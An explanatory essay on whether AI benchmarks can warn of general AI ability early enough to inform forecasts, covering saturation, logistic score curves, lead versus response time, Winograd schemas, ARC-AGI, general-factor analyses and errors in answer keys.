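# Can benchmarks measure general AI ability early enough to inform forecasts?

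## What does it mean for a benchmark to saturate too late?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters use them to estimate when AI will have enough general ability (competence across many different kinds of task) to change the economy or become dangerous. For these forecasts, the scores have to change early enough to give people time to prepare. A test is little help if every model fails it until shortly before AI reaches that point, or if every model passes it long before.

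The Winograd Schema Challenge shows how people build such a test. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. Each item comes from a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". Changing that word switches the meaning of "it" from the trophy to the suitcase, and a human reader makes the switch without noticing. The model has to say which object is meant. The testers pick one sentence from each pair at random, so a trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, has a 50% chance of working. Ernest Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about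 three pairs an hour. Many researchers report results on a standard set of 273 sentences.

The floor of a benchmark is the lowest score it can register, and the ceiling is the highest. For Winograd schemas the floor is effectively 50%, because guessing earns that much. The ceiling is 100% in principle, but on many benchmarks it is a little lower because some official answers are wrong. A benchmark can't measure differences in ability beyond either end, so a program that understands nothing and one that understands very little may both score 50%. The human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks. It is close to 100% for Winograd schemas but can be far below the ceiling on a hard science exam, where models' scores can keep rising after they exceed the human baseline.

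### Why a score near the ceiling stops being informative

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its attainable maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the top models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and that they be close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, and a new kind of model may still score measurably higher. Under this definition, reaching the human baseline does not count as saturation, since models at or above that level may still differ measurably.

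If two models score 95% and 97% on a 400-question test, they are eight questions, or 2 percentage points, apart. The usual 95% margin of error on that difference is about 2.7 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Akhtar and colleagues are more cautious and by default treat a 400-question test as if it had only 20 questions. By their index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated, but the index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so it would also flag a cluster well below the ceiling.

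Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the reason in a simple model. They write the power of a single question to separate models as

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best current models, and φ is a function that peaks when the two are equal. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how far the question has leaked into training data or become something developers optimise for. A question far below the models' ability separates nobody, because they all get it right, and one far above it separates nobody either. As *c* rises the easy questions drop out, until the ranking rests on a few hard ones. Esposito and Zhang assume the shape of φ; they do not estimate it from data. But the assumption is hard to quarrel with.

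A high score can still be useful. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task. But the score can't show how much further their ability goes.

### Steady progress, uneven scores

Forecasters commonly describe the path from floor to ceiling with a logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100, the formula is

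score = 100 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

where *x* is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the test. Here is an invented benchmark on which ability rises by the same amount every year.

| January of | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 2031 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 2032 | −2 | 12% |
| 2033 | 0 | 50% |
| 2034 | +2 | 88% |
| 2035 | +4 | 98% |
| 2036 | +6 | 99.8% |

In the first year the score rises by less than two points, and between 2032 and 2033 it rises by 38, although the underlying progress is identical. If the test had 100 questions, the first two rows would be the difference between roughly none right and two right, which nobody would take for a trend. A two-choice format makes the early years harder still to read: the floor moves up to 50%, and the 12% of January 2032 becomes 56%. (The curve is a convenient description. Nothing obliges real ability to rise in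 a straight line.)

### Lead time and response time

A target event is the real-world development a forecast is about. Lead time is the date of that event minus the date of the signal. A signal is usable only if the lead time is longer than the response time, the time needed to do something about the event.

Suppose the target event for the invented benchmark happens in July 2034, and a regulator has decided in advance to act when scores reach 50%. They reach 50% in January 2033, so the lead time is 18 months. If the regulator needs 24 months to pass a rule and hire inspectors, it will be six months late. The same scores would give an AI company that needs six months to tighten its security enough warning, with a year to spare.

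The regulator could choose a lower threshold. At 12%, the signal would come in January 2032, with 30 months of lead time. But the regulator would then be acting on a score that most people would read as failure, and false alarms would be more likely because scores on some benchmarks will stall at 12%. Nobody in January 2033 would know that the event was 18 months away, since lead time can only be forecast until the event happens.

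People have argued about this gap without putting numbers on it. In a 2020 article, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed several "canaries" whose collapse would warn of human-level AI, among them self-driving cars that match human drivers and AI doctors that handle the whole of a doctor's job. He wrote that after a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. *Response to Oren Etzioni* replies that human-level AI would probably be close by the time machines could do such things, and that preparation might take many years. Etzioni assumes a long lead time and a short response time, and his critic assumes the reverse. The critic has the stronger case on lead time, because a canary that requires nearly all of the ability in question is bound to collapse late. Neither gives an estimate that would settle how long preparation takes.

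### Two failures that look alike

Complaints that a benchmark "saturated" run together two different problems.

When a benchmark saturates too late, its score may barely move until the event being forecast is close. If the event in the invented example happens in January 2032, the score is 12% at that point and under 2% a year earlier. The benchmark saturates only after the event, too late to give advance warning.

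The other problem is that the benchmark's ceiling lies below the level of ability the event requires. If the event comes in 2040 instead, and the score reaches 98% in 2035, the score will then look the same whether the event is one year away or fifteen. This benchmark saturated too early, because its five-year lead doesn't help anyone estimate the date. The two problems also have different remedies. A test that moves late needs easier tasks that register partial progress, while a test with a low ceiling needs harder tasks or tasks of another kind.

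The Winograd Schema Challenge failed in both ways. When the organisers ran it as a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In 2018, on a version included in a wider set of language tests, the new language models did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Then in May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on the standard 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%, so anyone using the benchmark to track common sense in machines saw only a few months of progress.

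The systems that solved the Winograd schemas still lacked common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create or promote the challenge, conclude that solving the schemas is no surrogate for commonsense reasoning, let alone for intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in a February 2011 email, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding.

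That verdict may be a bit harsh. On a 2026 podcast from the research group Epoch AI, its head of benchmarking, Greg Burnham, argued that the Winograd results were a meaningful sign that computers could now handle ordinary language flexibly, which removed a large obstacle to their being useful. His colleague Tom Adamczewski doubted that AI would have had much impact if it had stopped improving at that level. Burnham also defended saturated benchmarks more generally, saying that even a test that models ace on the day of its release turns a vague impression of progress into something definite. That seems right, though knowing definitely what models can do now is different from being warned about what comes next.

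### Late for which event, and for whose decision?

Whether a benchmark saturates too late depends on the event being forecast and the decision the forecast is meant to inform. Burnham and Adamczewski disagree partly because they have different events in mind. The 2019 scores look like a fair warning if the event is people being able to talk to computers in plain language, but they look like the results of a test with a low ceiling if the event is AI transforming the economy.

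Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, build this into their method for finding early warning signs. The user chooses the event first. Experts then list the milestones on the way to it and draw a graph of which milestones depend on which. The warning signs are the milestones that unlock many others, or that block the only path to an important one. Two of their illustrations make good examples of target events, and a third comes from computer security:

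- Social media bots become convincing enough to manipulate voters cheaply. An election regulator would need its signal well before the next campaign.
- AI reaches what Cremer and Whittlestone call high-level machine intelligence, performing like an average adult on the key cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. Governments preparing for mass unemployment might need many years.
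- Attackers begin to use AI widely to break into computer systems. Defenders can patch some software in days, but replacing old equipment in a hospital or a power company takes far longer.

A benchmark of conversational skill might give ample warning of the first but almost none of the other two. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that the idea of a warning sign depends on some time lag between milestones, and that in some cases one capability could unlock the rest very quickly.

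### The "no fire alarm" argument

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known early statement of the worry. It goes further and denies that an adequate signal will ever come. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI with the breadth of human ability.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument is that experts close to a breakthrough have often failed to see it coming. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky adds that achievements in AI are a biased sample, because the impressive tasks that machines do first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned more about chess than about how near AGI was. This is a reason to expect tests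 to have low ceilings. He concludes that no sign short of AGI itself would let anyone know that it was ten, five or two years off.

Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named Winograd schemas, where results then stood at 50 to 60%, and felt sure they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years. About a year of that period remained when Yudkowsky was writing. By the timeline that Kocijan and colleagues give, the panellist was right, but results reached that level only about a year after the period ended. So even a correct forecast of what AI would not do left very little time before AI did it.

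The rest of Yudkowsky's argument is about how people influence each other's reactions. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weak evidence of a fire and is useful mainly because it makes it acceptable for everyone to leave at once. He says there will be signs that AGI is coming, but people will always be able to argue about them.

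Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, disputes this picture of how people come to act. She argues that real fire alarms don't work that way even for fires, and collects examples of people ignoring them. Concern about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering grew because evidence accumulated and a few people were willing to look foolish early, and she sees no reason why AI must be different. She also observes that people build fire alarms rather than find them. Somebody decides in advance what reading will trigger the alarm and what everyone must do when it sounds.

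Grace seems right to me about the social half of the argument. Her point about building alarms suggests a practical use for benchmarks, since a government or company can commit to a threshold and a response years before a model reaches it. The other half is harder to answer, because an alarm also needs a benchmark that detects the ability while there is still time to act, and agreeing on a threshold doesn't create one.

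## Can generality across tasks be measured as one quantity?

Anyone who wants early warning of general AI ability has to decide which number will trigger the warning. A single benchmark covers one kind of task, and the systems that solved the Winograd schemas had mastered little else. Cross-task generality is the breadth of a system's competence, including on kinds of task its developers never trained it on. Researchers have tried to measure it as the average score over many tasks, the share of domains in which a model passes some threshold, the score in its weakest domain, or the speed at which it learns new tasks. These numbers start to rise at different times, so the choice of measure partly determines how early a warning comes.

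### Averages, thresholds and the weakest domain

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To make this testable, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad families and shapes most modern intelligence tests. They score an AI on ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, hearing and speed, each worth a tenth of the total. The tasks resemble those psychologists give people, such as retelling a story or working out a hidden rule from feedback on guesses.

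GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 3 out of 10 for speed and zero for long-term memory storage (the ability to keep learning new things and retain them). As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models. The models' domain scores suggest quite different amounts of progress depending on how one combines them.

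| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten domains | 27% | 57% |
| Domains with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Domains with at least 90% | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Weakest domain | 0% | 0% |

The average rises first because progress in any domain raises it. The number of domains passed changes in jumps and depends heavily on the pass mark. The weakest domain's score didn't change while the average doubled, so a warning threshold of 50% would have been crossed by 2025 on the average but not on the weakest domain. The right measure depends on the event being forecast. Automating programming requires only some of the ten abilities, while replacing an employee who learns on the job also requires memory, however good the system is at mathematics.

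Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the average is too generous for just this reason. He replaces it with a family of averages:

score = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores in the *n* domains, and *p* sets how far a strong domain can compensate for a weak one. At *p* = 1 the result is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more, and in the limit only the weakest domain counts. At *p* = 0 the result is the geometric mean, with a tiny positive number replacing any score of zero. Fourati rejects the pure minimum as impractical, since it changes only when the worst domain does, and instead averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On that measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

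A drawback of his compromise is that a modest improvement in one ability can raise the score sharply. He considers a hypothetical model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage instead of zero. The ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but by his formula, his measure would more than double, to roughly 55%. A forecaster watching it would see little change for years and then a sudden jump.

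These disagreements disappear at a score of 100%, because an average can reach 100% only if every domain does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, interprets the Hendrycks definition this strictly, as requiring parity in every domain, so a system that falls short in any domain fails however high its average. This reading establishes what counts as AGI but doesn't help measure generality in the years before it. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score measures human-level cognition and does not directly predict automation.

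### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejected measuring intelligence by adding up skills. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises his objection: with enough data, developers can train a system to be skilled without it gaining any general capacity to reason. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill counts for more when the task is unlike anything the system has encountered, and for less when the system needed a lot of built-in knowledge or practice to acquire it.

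His test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The ARC tests have not given an early signal of general ability. In principle they should give the earliest signal of all, because a system that learns anything quickly will soon be good at everything, whatever its scores today. But scores on the second version went from probable noise to near saturation in about nineteen months. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the harder second one, where scores below 5% are probably noise, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The winner of that year's competition reached 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC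 Prize 2026* that the December 2026 winner scored 91% and three other teams passed 85%.

AI solved the third version even faster. It replaces static puzzles with small games that come without instructions, and scores depend partly on how many actions the player takes. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI learn. People can solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

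The same model scored only 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up. The two runs used different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model saves. The other also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

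A model's score can depend heavily on the test set-up, which is a real problem for anyone who wants one number. In the December results that Faisal gives, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% there and 100% with its reasoning preserved, and Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% and 97.5% in the same two set-ups. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role, because the harness doesn't solve any puzzles and mostly stops the model from forgetting what it has worked out.

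Low scores on these games were also a poor predictor of what models could do elsewhere. GPT-5.6 did badly at them even though it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

High scores don't guarantee breadth either. A model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 after its developers trained it from scratch. It presumably can't do much else. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 using an open model on limited hardware, and attributes the results to many engineering choices. People can evidently engineer a system to do well on tests of learning too, which is what Chollet wanted to rule out. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raised this doubt after o3's success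 on the first version of ARC-AGI, and proposed a different benchmark.

Other tests of learning have given less impressive results. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), published a few weeks before Astra's result, describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a long, strategic board game. The models started out reasonably well but barely improved with practice.

### Scores that rise together

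Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single number may be a useful summary of ability across tasks. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means the identical order and 0 means no relation. The median is 0.73. The correlation is almost as high for benchmarks in different fields (0.68), such as coding and mathematics, as for benchmarks in the same field (0.79).

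The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in human test scores in 1904 and attributed it to a single underlying "general intelligence". Psychologists developed factor analysis to study it. The method looks for a few hidden dimensions that can account for a table of scores, and measures how much of the variance (the spread of scores around their averages) each one explains. If one dimension explains most of the variance, researchers call it a general factor. Krakauer notes that in people the largest dimension typically explains 40 to 60%.

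Early results for AI were mixed. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors among 29 models, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance among 591 models on 12 tests. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence because the tests rely heavily on acquired knowledge. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) showed that a few components extracted from a table of benchmark scores could be used to predict performance on other tasks, including ones where a model acts on its own over many steps.

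Later analyses mostly find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) finds one that explains 74.5% of the variance shared by twelve benchmarks, using scores from 96 model configurations. Four of those benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and they did not form a separate factor.

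Part of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Arithmetic and vocabulary scores would agree almost perfectly across a group of children aged five to fifteen, because the older ones do better at both, but would agree much less within one school class. Zhu removes the part of the scores that a model's release date predicts, which lowers the dominant dimension's share by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes a similar correction for model size, which lowers the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. A general factor remains after both corrections, but it is weaker than in the raw scores.

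One number also leaves out some information that matters. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the rest. With the best statistical methods, three factors predicted modestly better than one. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) likewise finds a single general factor that doesn't explain all the variation in scores. Once that factor is accounted for, models that do well on a test of common sense tend to do worse on a test designed to catch popular misconceptions.

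Krakauer thinks the general factor is splitting into separate factors. On four benchmarks, the largest dimension explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 on, when companies began to train models specially for reasoning. He acknowledges that the 64% figure is based on four models. Zhu's data run to July 2026 and still have one dominant dimension, so the split looks doubtful.

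### A shared ability or many separate investments

A general factor in benchmark scores could have more than one cause. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but companies do all of that work before every release because customers want models that can do many things. The scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

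In Burnham's data, the general dimension explains about half of the variance. The next largest dimension separates models that are good at acting on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models at the computer-use end are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end are all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptionally good at mathematics as a result. That favours the contingent view a little, though the second dimension is only borderline significant.

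Some later evidence points the other way. According to Epoch AI, models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and companies probably never trained them on that game. Models also rebuild software nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones. Neither task is different enough from ordinary training material to settle the matter.

Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and absent from the training data, then checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. If scores rise at the usual pace, a shared ability is the better explanation, whereas if they stay flat until companies take an interest, the contingent view is the better one. One difficulty he sees is that outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Another is that benchmarks on which top models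 fail tend to get more attention, so a casual collection of unusual tests would overstate the evidence for the contingent view. The companies could run a cleaner experiment by adding training in only one domain and measuring how performance changes in the others.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the single factor partly to the limits of current benchmarks, many of which measure much the same thing. If so, more varied tests might yield more dimensions.

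Whether a shared ability or separate investments drive the scores makes a large difference to forecasting. If it is a shared ability, forecasters can use a general index to anticipate progress in domains that nobody has tested. If it is separate investments, they can use the index only for domains that companies choose to fund, and broad progress will continue only while that funding does.

### Passing twenty domains at once

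Suppose a target event requires competence in 20 domains, and a model has the same independent chance of passing each. Its chance of passing all 20 is the chance of passing one, raised to the 20th power. A model with a 90% chance in each domain passes all 20 only 12% of the time. At 95% this rises to 36%, and at 99% to 82%. An even chance of passing all 20 requires about 96.6% in each.

Complete generality goes from unlikely to probable across the three cases, but the average changes little. The model passes 18 domains on average in the first case, 19 in the second and 19.8 in the third, which would look like small final gains.

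Correlation between the domains changes the chance of passing all 20. If they were perfectly correlated, the model would pass all of them or none, so the chance of passing all 20 would equal the chance of passing one. Suppose instead that a single common cause decides all 20 results together half of the time, and that the results are independent the rest of the time. Any two domains then have a correlation of 0.5.

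| Chance of passing each domain | All 20, independent | All 20, correlation 0.5 | All 20, perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 51% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 65% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 90% | 99% |

The average number of passes is the same across each row because correlation changes only how often failures occur together. Failures can also be negatively correlated, for example when developers trade one strength for another. A model that always fails exactly one of the 20 domains, with each domain equally likely to be the one it fails, passes each domain 95% of the time but never passes all 20.

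The high correlations in the factor analyses come largely from comparing weak models with strong ones. The right-hand columns therefore suit a forecaster who doesn't know how strong next year's models will be, because a strong model would probably do well everywhere. A regulator examining a finished model already knows its general level. Apart from general ability and the Claude dimension, the variation in Burnham's data looked like noise, so the model's remaining gaps may be close to independent, and the regulator should expect odds nearer to the left-hand column.

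### Whether an AGI benchmark could exist

On the Epoch AI podcast, the host asked Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski whether saturating any benchmark could show for certain that AGI had arrived. Adamczewski doesn't find the label AGI very useful. He argues that AI systems are much better at some things than others, and that they could have huge effects on society and the economy before they can do nearly everything a person can. He would rather work out which capabilities matter most and build benchmarks for those.

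Burnham thinks one could combine many benchmarks into a "mega-benchmark", at great expense. He would most like to detect generalisation, where success at one task is strong evidence of success at another, as it more or less is in people. He finds the ARC approach plausible in spirit, even if AGI arrives only with "ARC-AGI-6, or whatever". He also mentions giving an AI the latest popular video game and seeing how well it plays.

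Adamczewski replies that generalisation may have many dimensions, so a system's skill at an unfamiliar game might tell us very little about how well it would do office temp work. In response, Burnham suggests keeping two very different benchmarks hidden, such as one of video games and one of temp work, and checking whether systems improve on both at once. He concedes that a company might happen to have bought training material that resembles one of them.

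Events since then favour Adamczewski on the narrower point. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on the ARC games in one set-up, yet Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks. Burnham's mega-benchmark would avoid this problem by including real tasks. But a model could get full marks on a test broad enough to certify AGI only once AGI existed, and if Adamczewski is right, some of the largest effects would have begun by then. Rising scores could still give earlier warning, provided somebody had decided beforehand whether a model that passes 90% of the test and fails the rest is close to AGI.

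## Why do broad benchmarks stay silent and then saturate quickly?

Burnham's mega-benchmark would help forecasters only if its score rose gradually, over enough years for people to act on it. But scores on many of the hardest benchmarks have stayed near the floor and then risen through most of the range in two years or less. This happens partly because of how scores are calculated and partly because of how people choose, check and pay for the tasks.

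### Steady progress on a steep curve

Writing the logistic curve with its parts separate makes it easier to see what sets the speed:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the logistic function, *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the score rises as ability passes difficulty. The midpoint is the date when ability equals difficulty and the score is 50%.

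Suppose α is 4 and models gain 0.55 units of ability a year, so α(*C* − *D*) grows by 2.2 a year. Two years before the midpoint, α(*C* − *D*) is −4.4 and the score is 1 / (1 + e^4.4), or about 1%. The score is 10% a year before the midpoint and 90% a year after it. Someone who ignores scores below 10% therefore gets one year's notice of the midpoint, however long researchers had been making progress before then. In general, the score takes 4.39 / (α × yearly gain in ability) years to climb from 10% to 90%, because it reaches those scores when α(*C* − *D*) is −2.197 and +2.197.

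The slope depends largely on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Imagine that the designer makes half of the tasks easier, so that models reach 50% on them two years sooner, and the other half harder, so that models get there two years later. The overall score two years before the midpoint is now 25% instead of 1%, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes more than five years. (It also stalls at about half marks on the way, which could fool a forecaster into thinking progress had stopped.)

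When scores are near zero, luck hides small improvements. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 problems are research-level. Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that in July 2025 the best model scored 6.3% on Tier 4 and most leading models scored zero. A score of 6.3% is three correct answers out of 48. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem gets none of them 62% of the time, and a model with a 3% chance still gets none 23% of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of a later model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved six problems in each run but only four of the same ones.

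### When every part has to be right

A model that must pass 20 domains at once can score very low until it is nearly perfect in each. Many benchmarks apply a similar rule within each task, giving credit only if the whole answer is right.

GDP.pdf, for example, tests how well models answer professional questions from long documents. It has 100 documents and 1,275 marking criteria written by experts, and a model earns credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. GPT-6 Astra had the best score in September 2026, 33.2%, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). If there is one task per document, an average task has about 13 criteria, and a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would pass about a third of the tasks. So Astra may be much better at this work than its score suggests.

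The rule also affects when the score moves. In the table below, the share of criteria met follows the curve from the numerical example, and each task has 13 independent criteria.

| Time | Criteria met | Tasks with all 13 met |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the midpoint | 1% | 0% |
| One year before | 10% | 0% |
| Midpoint | 50% | 0.01% |
| One year after | 90% | 26% |
| Two years after | 99% | 85% |
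| Three years after | 99.9% | 98% |

The all-or-nothing score reaches 10% about 21 months later than the share of criteria met. It then climbs from 10% to 90% in 17 months instead of 24, so forecasters get a later and shorter warning. In practice, systems that meet one criterion tend to meet the others too, which would make the all-or-nothing score rise somewhat earlier.

All-or-nothing marking is still useful for some work. A client may have no use for a report with one wrong figure, and then the strict score is the better guide to whether AI can do the job today. But partial credit gives earlier notice that AI will soon be able to do it.

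Long games have the same structure, because a player has to survive every stage to win. In six months, the leading models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At the hardest difficulty, the best model still won only 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

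### Tasks that current models just fail

People build benchmarks to compare existing models, so they look for tasks on which those models do badly. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), scores are weak evidence of economic impact partly because designers often calibrate benchmarks against what AI could do in the past rather than what people can do.

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known case. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts and is meant to test what current AI systems cannot do, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. One question asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports.

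Choosing tasks this way guarantees a low score at first. It may also make the later rise steep, since tasks that are just too hard for the same few models are likely to be similarly difficult, and a single advance in training can make many of them solvable. Burnham described three such advances on the Epoch AI podcast. Models at about the level of GPT-4 could suddenly do the easier language tasks, then the first reasoning models completely saturated some mathematics benchmarks, and more recently coding agents began to work. If this is right, ability itself has risen in jumps, and the example's steady 0.55 units a year is too smooth.

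GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, shows that a designer can choose differently. Its designers tested questions on people and kept those that the expert reviewers answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. Models scored well above the floor from the start, and Burnham counts the benchmark as a success because scores rose sharply when reasoning models arrived but didn't saturate.

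### Wrong answers and the real ceiling

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and current models can answer 90% of the other 950. If the organisers discard every question the models get right, 95 sound questions remain. All 50 faulty questions may remain too, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions would then rise from 5% to 34%.

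Something like this probably happened to Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, concluded that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers had not required a full accuracy check, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, which co-created the exam, then did its own check and put the figure at 18%.

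FrontierMath turned out to be worse, even though expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. Epoch AI first estimated, after re-reviewing a random sample, that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. That June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported that the full review had ended with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

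Errors on this scale lower the highest score a model can achieve. If a third of the problems are impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician scores about 67%, and a model that scores 60% is already near the ceiling. A forecaster who assumes the ceiling is 100% would think the model was only just past halfway. The first reviewers evidently missed most of the errors. When models fail almost everything, a problem with a wrong official answer looks like any other hard one, so the real ceiling may stay unknown until models are good enough to dispute the official answers.

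Coding benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of software engineering, are broken. Akhtar and colleagues note that in an older test from the same family, the automatic checks on many frequently failed tasks reject working programs. Errors can also raise scores. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a programming benchmark whose public checks let some incorrect programs pass.

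Some audits have found far fewer errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, and found 63 wrong answer keys, or 1.2% of the questions. That is a minimum, since it covers only disputed questions, and it is large enough to matter when the leading models are a point or two apart.

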